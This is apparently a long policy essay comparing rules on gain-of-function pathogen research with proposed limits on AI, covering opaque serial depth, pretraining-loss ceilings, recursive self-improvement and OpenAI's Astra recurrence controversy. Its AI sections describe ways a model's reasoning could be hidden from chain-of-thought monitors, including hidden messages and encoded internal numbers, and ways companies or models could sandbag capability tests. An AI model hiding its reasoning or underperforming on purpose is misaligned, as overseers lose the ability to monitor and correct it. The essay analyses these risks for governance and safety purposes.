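| Restriction | Research it covered | Who decided whether a project fell under it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012–13 | Work leading to H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread more easily between mammals | The researchers |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | The funding agency |
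| US review framework, 2017 | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, which referred projects to a health department group for advice |
| US policy, 2024 | Certain experiments on listed or otherwise hazardous agents, and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The researcher first, then the institution and the funding agency |
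| Executive order, May 2025 | Work that makes an agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, has one of seven outcomes and could have "significant societal consequences" | Grant holders and agency staff, subject to agency leaders |
| US policy, July 2026 | Work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences" | The researcher, the institution, the funding agency and a new review body |

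The first restriction was the simplest. Two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had made H5N1 viruses that could pass between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu research. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pledge covered one virus and one property, and the few people who did the work had signed it themselves. The virologist Michael Imperiale estimates in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do gain-of-function research of concern, only a handful of them American.

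No one is known to have broken the pause. The researchers ended it after a year, but asked colleagues in countries that had not settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government announced new policies within a month. It already required extra scrutiny of certain experiments on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, under a 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm.

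The funding pause of October 2014 followed a summer of accidents in federal laboratories. One laboratory had sent out live anthrax bacteria by mistake and another had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The NIH identified 21 projects that fell within the pause's definition. An agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and over three years the NIH let ten of the 21 go ahead under this exemption, five on flu and five on MERS.

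During the pause, a federal advisory board considered which experiments deserved special oversight. It concluded in 2016 that only a small subset did, namely those that could produce a pathogen both highly virulent and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. It also wanted oversight of privately funded work. The health department's 2017 framework adopted most of the board's criteria but applied only to research that the department funded. It excluded naturally occurring pathogens, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and some vaccine development. An agency had to refer for review any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but the reviewers' advice was not binding.

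GAO counted only three projects that had reached the reviewers by September 2022, all on flu and all from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The 2014 pause had stopped two of them. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) puts the total at four by July 2025. Over roughly the same period, the NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list. Most of those would not have qualified for review, since a project can involve a listed pathogen without making it more dangerous, but nobody outside the agencies could tell how many should have.

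The phrase "reasonably anticipated" was part of the trouble. One expert told GAO that it could mean the outcome was more likely than not, while others might take it to mean the outcome was certain. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of referring a project.

The 2024 policy was meant to fix this. It dropped the term "gain of function" as too vague and used "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains. It also defined "reasonably anticipated" as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist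 who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways", but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky projects.

Nobody found out whether the clearer wording would work. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it. On 7 May, the NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the order's definitions superseded the 2024 policy and that the agency would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June the NIH gave grant holders until the end of the month to identify any of their projects that met the new definition. A replacement policy was supposed to follow within a few months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that it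 was overdue.

The replacement finally came in July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. As with the earlier American restrictions, it is mainly a funding condition. The policy, from the United States Government (2026), refuses federal money for research likely to have any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These are:

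- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening useful immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A second category, "potential" dangerous research, can still get funding if a new government-wide review body is satisfied that the work won't turn into research in the first category. The researcher must declare in writing whether a project falls into either category. The institution certifies the declaration, the funding agency checks it, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project falls into neither. If a declaration is false, the institution can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to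 five years.

The policy is clearer about who decides than about what they are deciding. It defines "has the potential" in terms close to the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates research the government will not fund from research it may fund after review. Its definition of serious harm includes both a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm product. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

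### Harmless work halted and risky work let through

Lipsitch's worry had a recent precedent. In July 2025 the NIH suspended more than 40 awards under the executive order. At least 22 funded tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. The NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. If Imperiale is right that only a handful of American laboratories do the research of most concern, the great majority of these awards must have funded other work.

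Twelve of the tuberculosis awards were suspended under the clause on resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a laboratory-made pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. It also kills more than a million people a year, so delaying the research does harm. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that the suspensions also included some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

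The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that the agency had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, and that federal agencies disagreed about what the order meant. The society objected again in 2026, when its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend money on safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research that could help to detect and treat disease. Projects suspended in 2025 were to stay suspended until agencies issued guidance on the new policy, due in mid-November 2026, and set up the reviews.

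The wording was only partly to blame, since staff and leadership applied the same definition and came up with different lists. NIAID staff went through their projects and removed those they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's deputy director, then ordered them to submit the whole list for suspension. The NIH defended this in a public statement, which appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said the order covered anything that could potentially be dangerous, and that staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects really were.

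A broad reading is defensible for a short pause, because a harmless project loses little by stopping for a month while somebody checks it. The same reading is much harder to defend when the pause lasts over a year.

The opposite mistake has also been made. During the 2014 pause, the NIH funded research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether the pause covered the planned experiments. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* uses released emails to describe how an informal committee of NIH scientists advised on such cases. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover the work, partly because it applied to SARS and MERS viruses and nobody had shown that these bat viruses made people ill. However, the NIH required the researchers to stop and report if the new viruses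 grew much better than the natural one.

Some of the viruses later made specially bred mice sicker than the natural virus did. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the data and disputed what they showed. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group with a strong view of the matter, and these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic. But the case shows how a funder could reasonably conclude that a project was outside the definition and then see a result much like those the pause was meant to prevent.

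Any rule about what an experiment might produce has this problem. An embryologist knows when an embryo is 13 days old, but a virologist proposing an experiment often can't know what the virus will be like, since finding out may be the point of the experiment. Before the experiment begins, officials have to decide whether a result restriction applies to it.

Suppose a funder supports 1,000 projects on pathogens, of which ten are dangerous (the numbers here are invented). An official who reads the definition broadly might stop all ten, along with a fifth of the other 990. Fewer than 5% of the 208 suspended projects would then be dangerous. An official who reads the same definition narrowly might stop only three of the ten and no harmless ones. A better definition could reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas asking officials to be stricter or more lenient mostly reduces one kind by increasing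 the other.

The choice between them depends on what the person deciding fears. NIH scientists in 2016 worked for an agency that wanted the research done, and they knew the people doing it. The agency's leaders in 2025 had been appointed by a president who believed a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. Each group had a reason to favor one choice, and the definition did little to constrain them.

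### Other differences between the two fields

Clearer wording is only one possible reason the 14-day rule did better than the restrictions on flu research. For over 30 years, embryologists lacked the technical ability to break their rule, while flu researchers had already done the forbidden work when their restrictions began. The penalties also differ, since British embryologists risk prison and American virologists mostly risk their grants. Flu researchers could also argue that waiting might lead to more deaths in the next pandemic. Embryologists had no equally urgent reason to watch an embryo for a third week, although the work might eventually help to explain miscarriage.

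Politics also affected the two fields differently. Embryo research was part of a long-running dispute over abortion, and the 14-day limit was a compromise that both scientists and governments had reason to protect. After COVID-19, gain-of-function research became tied to the question of blame for the pandemic, and each new administration wanted to replace its predecessor's rules. The fate of the 2024 policy suggests that even a precise definition would probably not have survived.

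Comparisons within each field are more informative, because the people, money and politics stay roughly the same. In embryo research, the same Act contains an unclear term, "embryo", and a clear one, the 14-day limit. People have gone to court over the meaning of "embryo", and regulators in different countries have reached different answers about embryo models, but the 14-day limit has caused no comparable dispute.

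In pathogen research, the clearest rules are lists. The Federal Select Agent Program lists certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that keeps any of them must register and accept inspections, and it can easily check whether its pathogen is on the list. But a new pathogen isn't covered until officials add it. Officials told GAO that they hesitated to add the COVID-19 virus because the extra reporting and inspections would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories during an emergency. In late 2021 they added only certain hybrids of that virus with the original SARS virus. The 2026 policy relies less on lists and more on judging risk, which should catch new dangers that a list would miss but also lead to more argument about what the policy covers.

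Even that policy has some precise parts. It treats creating a mirror organism as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the United States now refuses to fund it. Scientists disagree about whether the ban is wise, according to Huxiu, but a researcher can tell fairly easily whether a plan to build a mirror bacterium falls under it. A tuberculosis researcher who plans to study drug resistance cannot be sure whether the policy covers the work, though the penalties are the same.

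## Can a forbidden AI design or capability be measured?

AI engineers have one advantage over virologists because they can describe a model's architecture exactly before training it. A rule about architecture could therefore be almost as definite as the embryologists' count of days, if somebody finds the right thing to count. It is harder to measure what a model can do or how much AI contributes to AI research.

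### Opaque serial depth

The best-developed measure of a design is opaque serial depth, the longest run of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind defined it formally in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each combining at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one.

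A large model performs a vast number of operations in a single pass, but most of them happen in parallel. Long plans and arguments need many steps in sequence, so a model with low depth has to write some of those steps down.

Counting layers would be simpler than measuring circuit depth, but engineers don't agree on what makes a layer, so a developer could relabel two layers as one. The circuit method avoids this problem, and it gives the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662. The exact depths are unknown because finding the shallowest circuit equivalent to a large network is probably intractable. But these bounds can only overstate a model's depth, so a developer that can show one valid circuit within a legal limit has proved that its model complies.

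Redwood Research has a version of its own. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for an ordinary model:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each text fragment, and *S* is the length of the text in fragments. The logarithms are rounded up. In a model with *d* = 8,192 and *S* = 131,072, each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The table applies this calculation to four invented designs.

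| Design | Layers passed through between written fragments | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, each run once | 100 | 8,600 |
| The same model, with 40 of its layers run three times | 180 | 15,500 |
| 180 layers, each run once | 180 | 15,500 |
| The 100-layer model, feeding its internal state back for 1,000 steps without text | 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

A rule against "recurrence" would forbid the second of these designs and allow the third, although both let a model reason for equally long without writing. Read literally, it would also forbid every current chatbot, since they all feed their own text back into themselves. A lawyer could narrow the definition to exclude feeding back text, but it would still cover both a model that repeats a few layers and one that reasons for a thousand steps without writing.

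A numerical limit separates them easily. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. A limit of 40,000 would allow every design in the table except the last, whose depth is more than 200 times the limit, so the drafters wouldn't need to get the figure exactly right. A fixed limit would also stop a developer from adding one more loop with each new model and arguing every time that the change is small.

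Developers would have to do the calculation themselves or give someone else their design details. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a tool that does it in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those of a careful hand calculation. The two methods count elementary steps differently, so a rule would have to specify which one applies. For secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both. Pachocki has already compared the depth of OpenAI's Astra with that of GPT-4 in roughly this way.

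### Staying shallow while hiding the reasoning

The measure's weak point is that users must judge which parts of a computation are "readable", meaning that a person can interpret them, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit. Some models produce text by diffusion, which means they draft a whole passage at once and then revise it several times. A 100-layer model that makes 50 drafts has a depth of about 100 layers if the drafts count as readable, but its depth could be 5,000 if they don't. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined one such model in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and concluded that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. But they warned that a model trained differently, for instance with much more reinforcement learning, might not.

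Redwood's version tries to define readable text in advance. Text counts as readable only if it comes from a part of the model that first learned to imitate material people can understand, such as prose or computer code. The developer must not add new symbols for the model to think in or train it to use ordinary words as a code for its internal numbers. This closes a loophole in which a model could do its real thinking in numbers and pass them along disguised as English.

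Other loopholes stay open, partly by design. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that people could agree on before training began, so they ignored most of what happens during training. A developer could use reinforcement learning until the chain of thought turned into gibberish, and the official depth would still be 8,600. It could also train the model to do several steps of reasoning in one pass, which would lose some of the written record without adding depth.

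A company could build a very deep model, keep it in the laboratory, and train a shallow one to imitate its answers. A rule that covered only released models would miss the deep one. Sheffield and colleagues worry that the shallow model might learn tricks it couldn't have discovered by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought, and they want companies to disclose this kind of training.

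The measure also sometimes overstates a model's depth. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth for its number of layers, but only because of long chains of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. But they consider the extra depth of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, somewhat concerning. A regulator with a strict limit would have to treat the two models alike or make exceptions.

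Depth is still useful despite these problems. It would identify the designs that people fear most before a company had spent months on training, whereas the main complaint against Hubinger's test was that it came only afterward. But a limit on depth restricts only how long a model can reason unseen. Somebody would still have to check that the text the model does write is informative.

### Log-perplexity and the shared ceiling

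Pachocki wants to limit capability rather than design, and his preferred measure comes from pretraining. A developer shows the model some text it has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*

*N* is the number of fragments, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to fragment *i*. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%, and 0.69 to about 50%.

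OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. In practice, a limit on capability would be a promise by developers not to let loss fall below a set level.

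OpenAI's models could soon reach a pretraining loss of 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

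Basing a limit on loss has advantages. Developers already track loss and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could anticipate reaching the limit. Pachocki also argues that such a limit works no matter how much of the development AI did. A regulator wouldn't have to find out whether a person or a machine came up with the idea behind a better model.

But he left most of the rule unspecified. He didn't give a figure for the first limit, and he wanted to base it on "perplexity and other measurements" without naming the others. His example of a milestone that would allow developers to cross the limit was a successor to reading chains of thought, but he didn't say how well the successor would have to work or who would judge it. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI employees answered early criticism by saying they weren't making a specific proposal. Leaving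 out these details is reasonable for an opening suggestion, but until someone adds them, nobody can comply with the rule or break it.

### Whose text, and whose fragments?

Even if nobody cheats, loss per fragment can't be compared directly between companies, because they cut text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one company cuts it into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,300. The first model's loss per fragment is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69. The second appears to be inside Pachocki's danger zone although it is no better at prediction. Dividing by characters instead of fragments would fix this, and OpenAI's employees said the adjustment was easy.

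Mowshowitz reports concern that OpenAI's figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how text is split into tokens. OpenAI admits that its test uses only a small amount of code. Some of the apparent pattern could therefore be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the recent acceleration.

No such adjustment works when the companies use different texts. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic tests its models on its own code, which may be easier or harder to predict than OpenAI's, so a score of 0.75 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.75 at the other. A shared ceiling would require comparing the heights of the two curves, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*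 (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that on Kaplan's account outsiders can compare only their slopes.

An outside body could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it. The text would have to be new because a model trained on it would get an artificially low score. It would have to be secret because a company that knew its contents could aim for an artificially high score.

The obvious way to cheat is to aim for a high loss. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cared about. If the test consisted of the company's own code, for example, the company could leave code in that style out of pretraining and teach it later. Davidmanheim accepted that deliberate sabotage on a particular dataset would be trivial, but thought loss was still harder to manipulate than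 most alternatives. That is probably right about accidental distortion, but companies have wanted a low loss for years, and a capability ceiling would give them their first reason to fake a high one.

### Moving the effort to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's strongest objection is that a company could fully comply with the ceiling and keep making its models more capable, because loss describes a model at the end of pretraining and doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Kaplan supports this with OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. oaoage lists these figures for four OpenAI models.

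| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places but differ by 15.5 points in capability. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o answered almost immediately. A rule set in 2024 that forbade models with a loss below 0.90 would have permitted o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower than o3 in capability.

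Anthropic chose these examples and scored a rival's models on its own index, which may be grounds for suspicion. Three of Anthropic's own models follow the same pattern, though. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. This comparison avoids the differences in units and test texts that make comparisons between companies unreliable. The pattern also fits Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures.

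So the example supports Kaplan's point, but only as an objection to a ceiling on loss alone. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements, which somebody would need to choose. A ceiling on loss would still slow developers if further progress eventually required better pretraining. How much it slowed them would depend on how much reinforcement learning could improve an existing model, which nobody outside the companies knows.

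The substitution could also make models harder to oversee. Kaplan warns that relying more on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". One reason, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that people can read a chain of thought mainly because the model learned to write by imitating people. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that produces right answers, whether or not anyone can follow it, so enough of it could make the chain of thought less like human writing. A company could respond to a ceiling on loss by using more reinforcement learning, without adding any opaque serial depth. It would then comply with both limits, yet have a more capable model whose reasoning was harder to read.

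Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also wants both independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies. He also thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter companies from manipulating the results. Combining measures makes substitution harder, because effort moved out of pretraining should still affect the capability score. But a company could train a model to do badly on the capability tests. Somebody would also have to decide what happens when the measures conflict.

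Unlike a fixed limit on loss, a fixed cap on computing power becomes looser every year, because companies are learning to get more from each operation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Some took far fewer, and they included models that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁶ operations per model would therefore not have stopped them.

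The same report describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A ceiling that applied only at release would not have covered it.

### Recursive self-improvement

It is even harder to say when a developer has started on recursive self-improvement. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from an AI tool is using AI to build AI, and so is a company whose agents choose the experiments, run them and train the next model while people watch. There are many small steps between these two cases, and each seems reasonable to a company that has taken the one before. For example, an engineer lets the model write one function, then a whole file, then test the file overnight.

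By 2026 frontier developers were using AI heavily in their own AI development. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share is easy to calculate but a poor measure of how fast research is progressing.

Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's time and that AI cuts that time to zero. The researcher finishes in 70% of the old time, a speed-up of only 1.4 times, although AI now writes 100% of the code. If AI then does half of the remaining work, the speed-up doubles to 2.9 times, but the share of code written by AI stays at 100%. This indicator would reach its maximum just as the process people worry about was starting. A limit on it would also be easy to evade. If the rule allowed AI to write no more than 80% of the code, engineers could retype or lightly edit some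 of Claude's work and record it as their own.

Output is also hard to measure. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and not quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without AI, and the question becomes harder to answer as they forget how they used to work. Employees would also have a reason to give low answers if high ones meant the company had to slow down.

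Fixed tests don't rely on people's impressions. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. But somebody had already set the goal and scoring method, and much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth trying.

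A rule could therefore allow AI to carry out research as long as people choose its direction. Anthropic has also tried to measure how well models make that choice. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. The November 2025 model's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's in 51% of cases, and the April 2026 model's in 64%. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person went wrong, and another copy of Claude did the judging. A rule that people must set the direction would also be easy to satisfy on paper. A manager could approve twenty AI-written proposals every morning and truthfully say that a person had chosen each one.

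METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, tried to measure the effect from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If a treaty limited companies to twice their earlier pace, METR's estimate couldn't have shown whether Anthropic was within the limit or well over it. This is a serious difficulty for Amodei's speed limit, which depends on someone being able to measure how fast capabilities are advancing.

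METR's figure also isn't comparable with the employees' fourfold estimate, because the employees were asked about their own output, whereas METR estimated the progress of the models. Researchers can get much more done without the models improving equally fast, for instance because everyone is waiting for the same computers to run their experiments. A rule that only prohibited AI from speeding up research more than threefold would let a company pick whichever figure was lower.

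METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other experts can't check how it reached them, and they would probably want to before a government ordered a company to slow down.

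### Limiting the inputs or the pace

Some researchers would instead measure what goes into AI research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. This requires a list of the activities that count toward the limit. They acknowledge that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect list, as they are for gain-of-function research, and would rather count some harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI.

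The simplest version of the limit would count everything a company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety research and product development, so that a company under the limit can still use its spare computers for that work. But every exemption gives companies a reason to relabel restricted work as exempt. A team improving the model's programming could call its work product development, and a better method of training a model to be honest might also be better for training it to do anything else. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping these exemptions if they prove too hard to judge.

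They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. This makes the rule much easier to administer, since nobody has to classify every conversation and small experiment. But research that uses little computing power can still lead to important advances. If researchers discover how to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, developers can train twice as many such models within the same limit from then on. The cap would have to fall as methods improved, and the regulator would need to know how fast they were improving.

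Stein-Perlman sees the same problem in limits on finished models, including Pachocki's. A company could stay below the limit while collecting better methods, which could all be used once the limit was lifted or somebody stole them. His first choice is caps on computing power, and his second is delays before deployment. Anthropic's 14-day wait is such a delay. Its length is as clear as the embryologists' limit, but it is unclear which uses of the new model count as research on making future models more capable.

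A limit on how fast capability may grow would avoid the need to list restricted activities or determine whether people or AI did the work. Governments could agree that the best models may gain no more than a certain number of points a year on a common index. This would also slow progress made entirely by people, which those worried only about self-improving AI might think unnecessary. It would also require tests hard enough to keep measuring the best models as they improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Mythos Preview could already work on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

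## Do AI developers keep their promises while rivals advance?

Even a limit that anyone can measure is worthless if developers abandon it when it becomes a burden. Skeptics expect them to do so because every developer fears that a rival will overtake it. AI companies began putting safety promises in writing only in about 2023, but by December 2026 several of those promises had become burdensome to keep.

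We can't judge whether a company broke a promise without knowing what it promised. In the best-known case, OpenAI decided to let its Astra model do a little more of its reasoning without writing it down, and it is surprisingly hard to tell what the company had promised.

### What researchers asked for in 2025

In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among them Pachocki and Hubinger, and outsiders who later criticised OpenAI over Astra. The paper argued that reading a model's reasoning was a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehaviour. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language, and grading the reasoning could teach a model to write whatever scored well. New architectures could remove the need to reason in text. For this last risk, the paper cited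 academic work on a technique similar to the one OpenAI reportedly adopted a year later.

They wanted developers to create tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. On architecture, they suggested only that a developer might "consider whether to proceed" with a design whose reasoning nobody could monitor, and explain its decision if it released the model.

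Neither the researchers nor their employers promised anything, and the researchers said their views were not necessarily those of their employers. They thought a developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a much better-behaved model. They also warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods. A company could have followed all their advice and still built a model that reasoned entirely in numbers, as long as it tested the model, weighed the results and explained its decision.

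Many people nevertheless came to treat readable reasoning as a rule. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, says that in the paper, researchers at the top labs told companies not to do this sort of thing. The post overstates what the researchers wrote, but a norm can exist without anyone signing it. The committee that called gene-edited pregnancies irresponsible in 2015 also had no power to bind anyone, but most biologists took its judgment seriously.

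### Recurrent depth in Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique OpenAI had used to improve its forthcoming model would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs the same text through some of the model's layers several times before the model writes the next fragment, so a small model can do some of what a larger one can. This saves computing power, and *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) notes that many business customers were complaining about the cost of the best models.

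So OpenAI had the means and a motive to use the technique heavily, but it apparently chose not to. In *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, 董 writes that OpenAI was limiting the number of loops to keep the model's reasoning visible.

Pachocki replied within about four hours. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. As Hashim points out, Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He argued that Astra still had to write down much of its reasoning, and he wanted to stop confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

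Pachocki's reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called it great news that Astra's depth had increased so little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was less satisfied. He had written that the news in the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had already gathered from the report that Astra's loops were limited, and his biggest concern was that later models would have many more. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but thought developers were now in something of a race to the bottom. Even if OpenAI went no further, its rivals might. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had told his followers before the reply that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

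These critics think the first exception matters more than its size. A norm against any recurrence is easy to state, but once a leading company makes a small exception, everyone has to argue about how much recurrence is too much. If each model after GPT-4 has twice the depth of the one before, the fifth will have 32 times GPT-4's depth, even if the developer defends every increase as modest.

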